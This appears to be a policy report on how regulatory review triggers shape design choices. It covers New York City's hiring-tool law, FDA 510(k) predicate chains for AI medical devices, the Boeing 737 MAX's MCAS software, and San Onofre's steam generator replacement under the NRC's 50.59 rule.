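The problem is that the exemptions depend on the reviewer's role, not on how many mistakes the reviewer catches. FDA already says some developers may need usability tests to find out whether doctors can independently review a recommendation. A regulator could ask those developers to plant errors in the tests and report how many the doctors caught.

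### New York City's hiring law

New York City lets employers judge whether their own human review exempts them from Local Law 144. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify the candidates.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the city defined that phrase narrowly. An employer is covered if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The employer has no duties under the law if recruiters treat the score as one of several equally weighted factors. Outsiders can't see how recruiters treat the score.

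For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some presumably used no such tool, and others may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that their recruiters didn't rely on one enough for the law to apply. The title refers to the problem that outsiders can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

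The regulator did little better. In *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), the New York State Comptroller's auditors re-examined 32 companies that the city's consumer and worker protection department had already checked. They found at least 17 possible cases of non-compliance, where the department had found one. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two, partly because the city's hotline sent callers to the wrong place in three-quarters of the auditors' test calls. Candidates who never receive a notice also have no way of knowing they have grounds to complain.

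A New York employer that decides the law doesn't apply to it doesn't have to tell anyone. The AI Act is better in this respect, because a provider that relies on Article 6(3) must register the system, which gives authorities a list to check. But a provider that decides its system has no listed use doesn't have to register it, and an authority would have to find the system as the Comptroller's auditors did, by going through companies one at a time.

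## Approving a product by comparison with an earlier one

In the United States, most medical devices that need review are judged against a device already on the market. The maker names this earlier device, called the predicate, and shows that the new one has the same intended use and is as safe and effective. FDA calls this substantial equivalence, and the route is known as 510(k), after a section of the device law. It is quick and cheap by the standards of medical regulation, but it is open only to products that resemble an earlier one, and the earlier one may not have been very good.

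### The steps of a 510(k) submission

FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), a guide for industry and FDA reviewers, describes the three classes into which Congress divided devices in 1976. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices also need special controls, which can include performance standards and patient registries. Class III devices have risks that FDA doesn't know how to manage with these controls, and they typically need premarket approval, the most demanding route. A new device starts in Class III automatically, however low its risk. If FDA finds it equivalent to an earlier Class II device, called a predicate, it moves to Class II.

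Suppose a firm has software that marks possible lung nodules on chest X-rays for a radiologist to check. The submission goes through a series of decisions, which DiMe's *510k Decision Making Flowchart* sets out in order:

1. The predicate must be legally on the market. The firm may choose an old or mediocre one. A voluntary recall doesn't rule a device out as a predicate, though removal from the market by FDA does.
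2. The two devices must have the same intended use. Marking nodules for a radiologist matches earlier detection software, but telling patients that they have cancer would not.
3. FDA checks whether the technology is the same. If the predicate follows hand-written rules and the new software uses a neural network, it isn't, and the review continues.
4. The new technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Whether the software finds nodules is the same question for both products. If the new software kept learning from each hospital's images, FDA might also have to ask whether it would still work next year, which never came up with the predicate.
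5. FDA decides whether the firm's test methods are acceptable, and then whether the results demonstrate equivalence.

For software like this, the results often come from a study in which several radiologists read the same X-rays with and without its help. Many other devices need only laboratory tests. FDA has drafted separate guidance on when a submission needs clinical data.

The firm must file at least 90 days before it starts selling, and it can't sell until FDA clears the device. If FDA finds that the device isn't equivalent to the earlier one, the device stays in Class III.

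### Routes for devices without a predicate

A firm with a new type of low- or moderate-risk device can make a De Novo request, which asks FDA to create a new category in Class I or II. The firm has to show that general or special controls would make the device reasonably safe and effective. Premarket approval is for Class III devices, and the maker has to prove safety and effectiveness with its own evidence, usually from clinical studies.

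The review times in the table come from *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025), a study of 168 AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024. The fees are FDA's standard fees for fiscal year 2025.

| Route | What the maker must show | Fee | Median review time for AI devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Equivalence to a predicate | $24,335 | 151 days |
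| De Novo | That controls can manage the risks of a new type of device | $162,235 | 372 days |
| Premarket approval | Safety and effectiveness, from the device's own evidence | $540,783 | No AI devices in 2024 |

A De Novo request took seven months longer than a 510(k). Some of that difference arises because new types of device raise harder questions, so a firm wouldn't necessarily save all seven months by finding a predicate. But the firm pays for the extra time whatever the reason for it, and delay was the largest cost in the invented example of the two redesigns.

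A firm that makes a successful De Novo request also helps its competitors. In February 2023, FDA granted one for software that uses machine learning to take measurements from medical images, and it published the new category in June 2026 in the Federal Register's *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026). PolicyRisk's *FDA Eases Path for AI Radiology Tools* (2026) explains that later makers can cite that first device as a predicate and use the less burdensome 510(k) route. A firm with a new idea may therefore do better to wait for another firm to make the first request, or to describe its idea as similar to an existing product.

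### Familiar claims and narrow functions

The maker writes the statement of intended use, so it has some choice about how new its product sounds. In September 2026, DeepHealth got 510(k) clearance for chest X-ray software built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), the product detects and locates suspected abnormalities, as detection software has done since the 1990s. That description may well be accurate, but it also means that a very different kind of technology could reach the market by the ordinary 510(k) route.

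*FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* (Lenz, 2025) points out that FDA's public list of AI devices makes it easier to find an earlier device with similar technology to use as a predicate. Developers use the list as a guide to what has already passed, much as Chrysler could use the regulator's answer about removable seats.

Some firms make larger claims to customers than to FDA. The study of 2024 devices cites an earlier review in which nearly a fifth of AI devices on the American market were advertised as having abilities that their clearances didn't cover. A regulator can catch this without access to the model by comparing advertisements with clearances.

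Narrow functions are also easier to clear because a firm needs separate test cases and evidence for each disease it claims its software can find. A firm whose model can recognise 100 abnormalities may seek clearance for five and switch off the rest.

### The petition to exempt radiology software

In October 2025 the Australian company Harrison.ai, through the consultancy Rubrum Advising, petitioned FDA to exempt some radiology software from 510(k). According to Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the company argued that makers often limit what they offer in the United States and seek clearance for narrowly defined tasks on particular types of scan.

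In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai describes software that checks an X-ray for more than 100 findings at once, and says that radiologists in Sydney, London and Hong Kong have access to such tools. In the United States, the company has nine clearances that cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain scans. Whether American patients are worse off depends on how reliable the model is on the findings that the company left out, which only test results for those findings could show. Leaving them out protects patients if the model is unreliable on them, but if it is reliable, some patients will get a late diagnosis that the software could have prevented.

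The exemption would have applied to makers that already had a clearance. A firm with clearance for triage software, which moves urgent scans up the queue, could have released further triage products without a 510(k). A clearance for either detection or diagnosis software would have exempted later products of both kinds. In return, firms would have had to monitor their products after sale, train users and publish more information. The special controls would still have applied.

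Under the proposed exemption, only a firm's first product would have needed review, so a firm would have had a reason to start with its easiest one. The American College of Radiology expected most makers to act in good faith but warned of "strategically flexible interpretations", according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*.

FDA can exempt a Class II device if review isn't necessary to assure its safety and effectiveness. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) gives four factors that the agency generally considers:

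- whether the type of device has a significant history of misleading claims or inherent risks
- whether the agency knows well which characteristics make it safe and effective
- whether users would notice a harmful change before it hurt anyone, or the change would add little risk
- whether changes would be likely to move the device into another class

FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026, about three weeks before the 180-day deadline after which it would have succeeded automatically. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *This Week at FDA* that the agency gave both legal and public-interest reasons.

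FDA's letter, which Carey quotes at length in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, mainly argued that clearing one product doesn't show that a firm can develop the next one well. A firm that has built software to detect a disease may lack the expertise, images or testing methods to build software that diagnoses it. FDA also rejected the petition's assumption that radiologists would notice errors. When software flags a spot on a screening mammogram, the doctor often can't tell whether it is right without a biopsy. This agrees with the experiment described earlier, in which radiologists mostly followed wrong suggestions. Under the petition, each maker would also have written its own monitoring plan, and FDA would have had no mechanism to evaluate it.

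The letter also states that, over several years, FDA put on hold every submission it later cleared under one of the product codes for this software. In each case the reasons included problems with the performance tests or their results, and many of the makers already had a clearance for similar software. Harrison.ai cites the same figure as a sign that FDA's expectations should be reexamined. The holds could mean that firms submit weak studies or that FDA is unclear about what it wants. Either way, FDA has the better argument on the question the petition raised, because makers' experience is a poor substitute for review if they still can't produce an acceptable study at the first attempt.

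Most of the more than 45 comments opposed the exemption, though Harrison.ai says there was broad agreement about the gap between the United States and other countries. FDA suggested that makers could get part of what they wanted from change plans approved in advance. Harrison.ai replied that these wouldn't help, since the obstacle is the evidence FDA requires for a product with many findings. It wants FDA to rely more on tests of the software alone and on data from abroad.

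Harrison.ai proposes that FDA track products that makers narrow in response to its feedback, which the company says FDA does not do systematically. FDA already tracks applications that makers withdraw and those it turns down. Recording which findings each maker dropped, and why, would be useful even to people who think FDA was right, because it could show whether review was removing bad functions or good ones.

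FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a log of the agency's device announcements, lists another Federal Register notice under the petition's title on 16 September 2026. The notice is probably the formal order that the law requires after a decision.

### How small losses add up

Comparison with a predicate can also let performance decline over successive devices, even when firms aren't trying to avoid review. Suppose a device detects 92 per cent of cases of a disease, and reviewers accept a new device as equivalent if its detection rate is at most 2 percentage points below that of its immediate predicate. The figures are invented, and FDA has no general rule of this kind. In the table, each new device detects as few cases as the rule allows, and the next maker uses it as a predicate.

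| Device | Share of cases detected | Cases missed per 1,000 | Within 2 points of its predicate? | Within 2 points of the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 80 | – | – |
| First successor | 90% | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 88% | 120 | Yes | No |
| Third | 86% | 140 | Yes | No |
| Fourth | 84% | 160 | Yes | No |
| Fifth | 82% | 180 | Yes | No |

After five lawful steps, the newest device misses more than twice as many cases as the original. The AI devices that FDA cleared in 2024 had predicates with a median age of 2.2 years. At that pace, the five steps would take about 11 years, and few reviewers would see more than two or three of them.

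This is a worst case. Makers usually want to sell a better product than the last one, and a hospital that compares devices won't buy the fifth. Chance also matters, because a study only estimates how many cases a device detects. If reviewers look only at the measured result, a device that is truly 2 points worse passes about half the time, and five in a row would pass about once in 32 tries. If the maker must rule out a loss of 2 points with the usual statistical confidence, such a device passes about once in 40 tries, and five passes in a row are practically impossible. But a device only 1 point worse could still pass reliably if its maker ran a large enough study, and ten such steps would also end at 82 per cent.

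A fixed standard stops the decline however many steps there are. If no device may detect fewer than 90 per cent of cases, the first successor passes and the second fails. The regulator also has to limit false alarms, since software can find more cases by flagging more patients. It has to test every device on the same cases, because 92 per cent on obvious tumours may be worse than 85 per cent on faint ones. And it has to raise the standard as technology improves, or makers will have little regulatory reason to do better than 90 per cent when the best devices reach 97. Developers of frontier AI models face the same choice of reference point when they compare each release with the one before.

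FDA can already require Class II devices to meet performance standards, as part of the special controls for that class. Since 2019 it has also let makers of some simple, well-understood devices, such as certain catheters, meet criteria set by the agency instead of testing their product directly against a predicate. But that route is optional, so a maker whose product would fail the criteria can still look for a weaker predicate.

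### Metal hips and recalled predicates

Metal-on-metal hip implants show how long a chain of comparisons can become. In these implants, a metal ball turns in a metal cup, and wear can release particles that damage the surrounding tissue. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the predicates of DePuy's ASR XL, and the predicates of those predicates, through 95 devices and more than five decades. The line went back to metal hips from before 1976 that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed.

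FDA cleared the ASR XL hip implant without a clinical trial. DePuy recalled it and a related implant in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of the two devices worldwide. British registry data showed that about 13 per cent of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years, several times the rate for conventional hips. A trial might not have caught the problem, since many of the failures came years after surgery. But the clearance shows that FDA could find a device equivalent to earlier ones without anyone checking how those had performed in patients.

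The law made this easier. Metal-on-metal hips were in Class III, but according to FDA's guide, makers could use 510(k) for types of device from before 1976 until the agency specifically required premarket approval. FDA required it for these hips in 2016, and no maker had an approved metal-on-metal hip when the requirement took effect.

In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues (2023) looked across many devices for the pattern seen in that one hip. They started with 156 devices that had come through 510(k) and had a Class I recall, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44 per cent) had relied on a predicate that itself had a Class I recall. Compared with matched controls, devices with recalled predicates were about 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall.

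A recalled predicate needn't be the cause of a later device's recall. Some types of device, such as ventilators, are dangerous whenever they fail, so both the predicate and the new device are more likely to have serious recalls. But a reviewer can use the pattern as a warning without knowing the cause. In non-binding draft guidance from 2023, FDA proposed that makers choose predicates without design-related recalls or unresolved safety problems. A stricter rule could require a maker that cites a recalled predicate to show that it has removed the fault from the new device.

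### The predicates of AI devices

FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The true number is higher, since the agency finds entries mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, as FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* explains. Of 1,430 devices that researchers took from the list up to the end of 2025, 1,376 (96 per cent) had come through 510(k), according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

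Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, treats the 96 per cent as a clear sign that the system has failed. Kim argues that machine learning doesn't fit the idea of equivalence, and would rather regulate medical AI as a drug or set up a new centre for it. But the share alone is weak evidence of failure, because Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, put the 510(k) share at 98 per cent for all devices that need review before sale. Kim also describes 510(k) as designed to eliminate safety and efficacy testing, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that FDA held up every submission under one product code over its tests.

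The predicates themselves are more concerning. In *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Medical Devices and Their 510(k) Predicate Networks*, Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced the chains of predicates behind AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain. A device that measures an organ may therefore trace back to one that only improved the image, even though the earlier device's record is little evidence of how well the later one measures.

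The pattern had barely changed by 2024. Of the 141 different predicates that makers cited that year, 50 were not AI devices. All but four had reached the market through 510(k), so FDA was nearly always comparing a new device with one it had also cleared by comparison.

Public records make it hard to tell whether performance declines along these chains. Only 49 of the 168 devices in the 2024 study had a public summary that gave both sensitivity (the share of sick patients the device detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). Some of the others don't diagnose anything, so these measures don't apply to them. FDA also sees data that it doesn't publish. Still, doctors and outside researchers would usually lack the numbers to repeat the drift calculation with real devices.

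Many AI devices may have no clinical performance studies. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reports that Siontis and colleagues examined 903 AI devices on FDA's list up to August 2024 and found such studies for 505 of them, or 56 per cent. Almost a quarter of the submissions stated that there had been no such study, and nearly a fifth didn't specify.

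Makers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices, or 4.8 per cent, on average 1.2 years after authorisation. That isn't obviously a bad record, but many of the devices were too new to have had time to fail, which lowers both the recall rate and the average time to recall. Muehlematter and colleagues found that only a few recalls might have involved the AI itself. But someone has to notice a fault before it can lead to a recall, and it could take years to notice that software misses one tumour in ten instead of one in twelve.

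### Why regulators keep the route

Patients who can't get a new device will usually get the old one, so if the new one is at least as good, delaying it for a large trial protects nobody. Shapiro considers equivalence the right approach for most devices, and the case for it is strong for small improvements to a proven design. A maker that adds a clearer alarm to an infusion pump doesn't need to prove again that pumps deliver drugs. If it had to, it might keep the old alarm.

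The route also lets a competitor sell a similar device without repeating all of the first maker's research, which should lower prices. Few regulators could manage without a shortcut like this. The FDA authorised more than 300 AI devices in 2025, while it usually grants only a few dozen new premarket approvals a year for devices of all kinds.

This argument depends on the predicate being a good device that doctors still use. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, recommended replacing 510(k), partly because nobody had systematically reviewed the pre-1976 devices at the start of many chains, but the FDA kept it. A more modest reform would require makers to compare a new device with a good one in current use, even if they would prefer an older one. That would preserve most of the savings and would have ruled out the abandoned metal hips as predicates.

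Comparison works least well when no suitable earlier product exists. As of September 2026, FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The first authorisation may be coming. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that in March the agency gave a patient-facing product from RecovryAI "breakthrough" status, which brings priority review. In an August discussion paper, FDA (2026) raised the possibility of evaluating generative AI devices through benchmarks, followed by confirmation in clinical use. If every device had to pass the same benchmark, the fifth product in a chain would have to meet the same standard as the first. FDA would need to keep the test cases secret so that developers could not train their models on the answers.

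## Deciding which changes need a new review: an aircraft and a nuclear plant

Regulators can usually only guess why a manufacturer chose a design, but in two cases engineering documents record a wish to avoid a new review. Boeing wanted pilots to move to the 737 MAX without simulator training, and Southern California Edison wanted to replace the steam generators at its San Onofre nuclear plant without asking for a licence amendment. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, and the plant closed permanently. The documents are good evidence of motive but weaker evidence that a new review would have prevented the failures.

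### How the FAA reviews a changed aircraft

An aircraft maker can apply to amend its existing type certificate unless a change is extensive enough to require a new one. The MAX was the twelfth derivative of the original 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), and the FAA granted its amended certificate on 8 March 2017. Boeing had commercial reasons to take this route, because Airbus was already selling a more efficient version of its A320 and a new airliner would have taken Boeing years longer.

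The changed product rule determines which safety requirements an amended design must meet. Under eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, the maker must show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the requirements in force when the maker applies for the change. The maker can still use older requirements if the FAA finds that the change isn't significant. It can also use them for areas that the change doesn't affect, or where meeting the newer requirements would add little safety or be impractical.

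The FAA tightened the rule because makers were producing fewer new designs and more products with multiple changes to old ones, as it explained in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000). The FAA has to consider earlier relevant changes when it decides whether a new one is significant, so a maker shouldn't be able to avoid a new review by splitting a large change into small ones. But the review covers only part of the aircraft. In *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), the FAA said the rule's purpose was to evaluate the change and its effects, not to certify the entire product again. This saves a great deal of work, but it requires knowing which areas the change affects.

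The FAA allowed Boeing to use the "impractical" exception for the MAX's cockpit warnings. Newer airliners have a central system that sorts warnings by urgency. Boeing estimated that full compliance with the newer requirement would cost more than $10 billion.

### The trigger for simulator training

A separate FAA board decides how much training pilots need when they move from one version of an aircraft to another. It assigns a level from A, which can be a handout, to E, which requires a full simulator or the aircraft itself. Level B is typically a lesson on a computer. Simulator training costs airlines much more because they have to take pilots off their normal flights and book time on a limited number of simulators.

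The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes Level B training as a design objective for the MAX. Boeing had also agreed in a 2011 contract to pay Southwest Airlines, which flies only 737s, $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Part of the cost of a review was therefore set in advance, unlike in the invented example of the two redesigns.

### What MCAS did

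The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and further forward to keep them clear of the ground. In some steep manoeuvres, the engine housings produced extra lift ahead of the wing. This made the control column feel lighter as the aircraft approached a stall, but certification rules require the pilot to feel more resistance at that point. Boeing's engineers tried small aerodynamic changes, but these weren't enough, so they turned to software.

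The software was called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It worked by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. In the version that airlines received, it followed these steps:

1. With the autopilot off and the flaps up, a flight computer read the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, from one sensor.
2. If the angle was too high, MCAS tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down, by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds.
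3. The pilot could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control column.
4. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again if the sensor still showed a high angle.

MCAS stopped pushing the nose down once a working sensor registered a lower angle of attack, but it kept pushing if the sensor was stuck on a high reading.

Boeing first designed MCAS for rare manoeuvres at high speed, and that version was much weaker than the later one. During flight tests in early 2016, Boeing found a similar handling problem at low speed. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so MCAS had to move it further. The first version also activated only under high g-force, which a slow stall doesn't produce, so Boeing removed that condition.

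| | First design | After the 2016 change | After the crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it could act | High speed | High and low speed | High and low speed |
| What activated it | One angle sensor and a high g-force | One angle sensor | Two angle sensors that agree |
| Largest movement at a time | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees | Limited so that the pilot can overpower it |
| Repeated activation | Possible | Possible | Once for each high-angle event |

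The stabilizer could travel a little under 5 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two full activations could use up nearly all of it.

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but each flight computer read only the one on its own side. Boeing considered this acceptable because it had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a category that did not require protection against the failure of a single sensor. The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure recounts that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. A Boeing engineer asked in a 2015 email whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. Boeing kept both the rating and the single sensor when it made MCAS more powerful.

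### How Boeing described the software

In June 2013, Boeing staff met to discuss what to call MCAS. They warned in the minutes that emphasising it as a new function could mean more certification and training work. They planned to keep using the name inside the company but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, a function that earlier 737s had. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf agreed. The description had some basis, since both functions move the stabilizer without a command from the pilot, but it drew attention away from what was new.

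On 30 March 2016, Boeing managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS. The same day, the 737's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials responsible for training agreed, believing that MCAS operated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. They didn't know about the low-speed version, though some FAA flight-test staff did. The FAA provisionally approved Level B training that August. When Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, considered simulator training for its pilots in 2017, Boeing persuaded it not to.

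In January 2021, Boeing admitted in an agreement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, in 2022. A judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing in November 2025 at the government's request.

The FAA would not have accepted the MAX's training classification if it had known everything Boeing knew, so the classification doesn't count as lawful avoidance. After the crashes, when the FAA understood MCAS, it made pilots train in a simulator before they could fly the MAX again, even though Boeing had made the software much safer. The decision to amend an old certificate is different, because the rules allowed it and the FAA knew that the MAX was a derivative.

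### The two crashes

A mechanic fitted a faulty angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air MAX in October 2018. On the aircraft's next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to counteract it. A third pilot riding in the cockpit told them to cut electrical power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain reported some of the warnings but not the stabilizer problem. The next day, 29 October, a different crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

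On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed soon after take-off. MCAS activated four times and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 on board. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and the FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020.

### What the Boeing record proves

The contract and the minutes show that Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training and that this affected how it described MCAS, but not that it added MCAS for this reason. Boeing needed MCAS, or some other remedy, to meet the handling requirement.

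The evidence about the single sensor is less direct. Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, complained internally after the second crash that managers had rejected a system for calculating airspeed independently, partly because it might require training. He thought the system might have detected a bad angle-of-attack reading. His is one employee's account and concerns a system other than MCAS. Boeing's hazard rating is enough to explain why MCAS had one sensor.

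The effect of the missing training is also uncertain. The third pilot on the Lion Air flight showed that a crew could save the aircraft if someone knew what to do. But by the time of the Ethiopian crash, the FAA and Boeing had told airlines to cut power to the stabilizer motor in such cases. The Ethiopian crew did so, couldn't move the stabilizer by hand, and restored the power. Simulators at the time also didn't reproduce this kind of failure accurately. Comparing the two sensors would have been more reliable than training, because it would have prevented both crashes whatever the pilots knew.

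If Boeing had told the training officials that MCAS could act repeatedly at low speed, they might have asked what happened when a sensor failed. This is the most plausible way that avoiding the training trigger contributed to the crashes. A new type certificate would not necessarily have helped. Boeing's 787 was a completely new design with its own certificate, and the FAA still grounded it in 2013 because its batteries overheated.

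Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure replied that two crashes of a "compliant airplane" proved the regulatory system "fundamentally flawed". The crashes don't quite prove that, because the committee also found that Boeing had withheld crucial information, and no system works well if the regulator doesn't get the facts. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a "culture of concealment" among the report's five main factors. Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That is a reason to be cautious about the report's conclusions, but not to doubt the Boeing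 minutes and contracts that the committee published.

### The 2020 reform law

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires makers of large airliners to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. For a significant change, they must also assess how a failure would affect the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times, and update the assessment if they change the design again. These requirements would have covered the expansion of MCAS in 2016.

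The Act also bars aircraft makers from offering buyers a rebate linked to the amount of training, as in the Southwest contract, before the FAA has set the aircraft's training requirements. This removes one incentive to fight the regulator, though airlines will still prefer an aircraft that needs less training.

Congress passed a law that would, after two years, bar the FAA from certifying airliners without modern crew alerting. In 2022 it waived the bar for the two versions of the MAX that the FAA hadn't yet certified, on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements. The original law also told the FAA to reconsider the changed product rule and look at changes in the context of the whole aircraft. In August 2026, the rule's opening paragraph in the eCFR still referred to "the change and areas affected by the change".

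### San Onofre and the 50.59 rule

American nuclear plants operate under licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.59, lets the owner make some changes without asking the NRC first. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014) describes three steps:

1. **Screening.** The owner checks whether the change needs an evaluation at all, using the plant's safety analysis report, the main description of how the plant works.
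2. **Evaluation.** The owner applies eight criteria. It needs a licence amendment if, for example, the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident. It also needs one if it replaces a safety calculation method with another that the NRC hasn't approved for the purpose.
3. **Documentation.** The owner records its reasons and reports the change to the NRC.

An amendment takes longer because the NRC has to review the request, and members of the public can ask for a hearing. The NRC couldn't do this for every change. Owners carry out about 475 screenings and five full evaluations per reactor each year, or about 49,000 across the country. Plants usually replaced even their steam generators under 50.59. Since 1989, 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had done so, while six had replaced them after an amendment.

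In a steam generator, hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the clean water around them. Edison hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in 2004 to build four replacement steam generators for San Onofre's two working reactors, Units 2 and 3. Mitsubishi used a tube alloy that resisted corrosion better than the old one but conducted heat about 10 per cent less well. To compensate, it increased the tubes' surface area by 11 per cent, though the new generators had to fit into the same space.

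### The leak and the closure

On 31 January 2012, after Unit 3's new generators had run for about 11 months, one of them began leaking about 82 gallons (310 litres) of radioactive water a day. Edison estimated that a member of the public could have received a dose of 0.00005 millirem, one two-millionth of the annual limit (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015, *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*). But eight tubes later failed pressure tests, and about 160 tubes in each of Unit 3's generators had been knocking against neighbouring tubes.

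Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Root Cause Analysis Report for tube wear* explains why the tubes wore out. Fast, dry steam made them vibrate within the plane of their U-shaped bends. The designers had guarded against vibration at right angles to that plane and assumed this would also prevent vibration within it. Mitsubishi had also tried to leave almost no gap between the tubes and their support bars, but the bars then pressed too lightly to hold the tubes still. Mitsubishi made Unit 3's parts more precisely than Unit 2's, which halved the force of the bars on the tubes. Unit 3's tubes therefore wore out much faster, and only two tubes in Unit 2 had the same kind of wear.

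Edison proposed to restart Unit 2 at 70 per cent power. In June 2013, before the NRC had finished reviewing the plan, Edison announced that both reactors would close permanently. The replacement had cost at least $780 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials rejected some fixes to San Onofre plant, report shows* (2013).

### The design changes that Mitsubishi and Edison rejected

Edison told Mitsubishi Heavy Industries from the beginning, in its specification, that it intended to justify the new generators under 50.59. Mitsubishi acknowledges that this imposed "physical and other constraints" on the design. Engineers from both companies noticed that the steam would be drier than in earlier designs. They considered enlarging the channel that returns water to the tubes, widening the openings in the plates that support the tubes, and removing one of the plates.

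They rejected all of these. The report says that each had unacceptable consequences, and that one difficulty was that the changes could "impede the ability to justify" the design under 50.59. This is unusually direct evidence that a review trigger influenced an engineering decision, but it doesn't show how much, because the report mentions other difficulties without ranking them. The NRC published a redacted version, which omits the report's three contributing causes.

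Senator Barbara Boxer and Representative Edward Markey, who had seen a leaked copy, alleged that the companies had known about serious problems and rejected safety improvements to avoid a more rigorous review. Friends of the Earth (2013), an environmental group, said the published version confirmed this. Mitsubishi answered that none of the alternatives would have affected the steam enough to justify such a large change. Its lawyer added that some of them might have made other parts of the design less safe.

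Edison denied that it had rejected changes simply to avoid an amendment, and said that Mitsubishi had never warned it that the steam conditions could make the tubes fail. In a statement of 13 March, Southern California Edison (2013) argued that Mitsubishi's letter to the NRC proved the allegations false. A few days earlier, it had pointed to Mitsubishi's faulty computer modelling. The companies were also disputing who should pay, so each had a reason to minimise its own part. Still, the record supports both companies on one important point, since nothing in Mitsubishi's report suggests that the engineers who knew the steam was unusually dry also knew it would destroy the tubes.

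### The NRC's answer

The NRC also had to decide whether an owner may design a change so that it needs no license amendment. Friends of the Earth pointed out that Edison had asked bidders for generators that would not need one. In their review, Dapas and colleagues saw no safety or compliance concern in this, because a change that meets the criteria for proceeding without an amendment adds no more than a minimal risk. NRC-approved guidance lists redesigning a change as an option for an owner who would otherwise need approval.

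This reasoning is sound if the owner's evaluation is right. At San Onofre, the evaluation relied on a design that nobody had checked properly. NRC inspectors found that Mitsubishi's computer model hadn't correctly adjusted the steam speeds for the tube arrangement, and that there had been chances to catch the error (NRC 2013). The NRC later cited Edison for failing to verify the design, and Dapas and colleagues concluded that the 50.59 evaluation had no bearing on the underlying fault. In their view, engineers should establish that a change is safe before they ask whether it needs approval.

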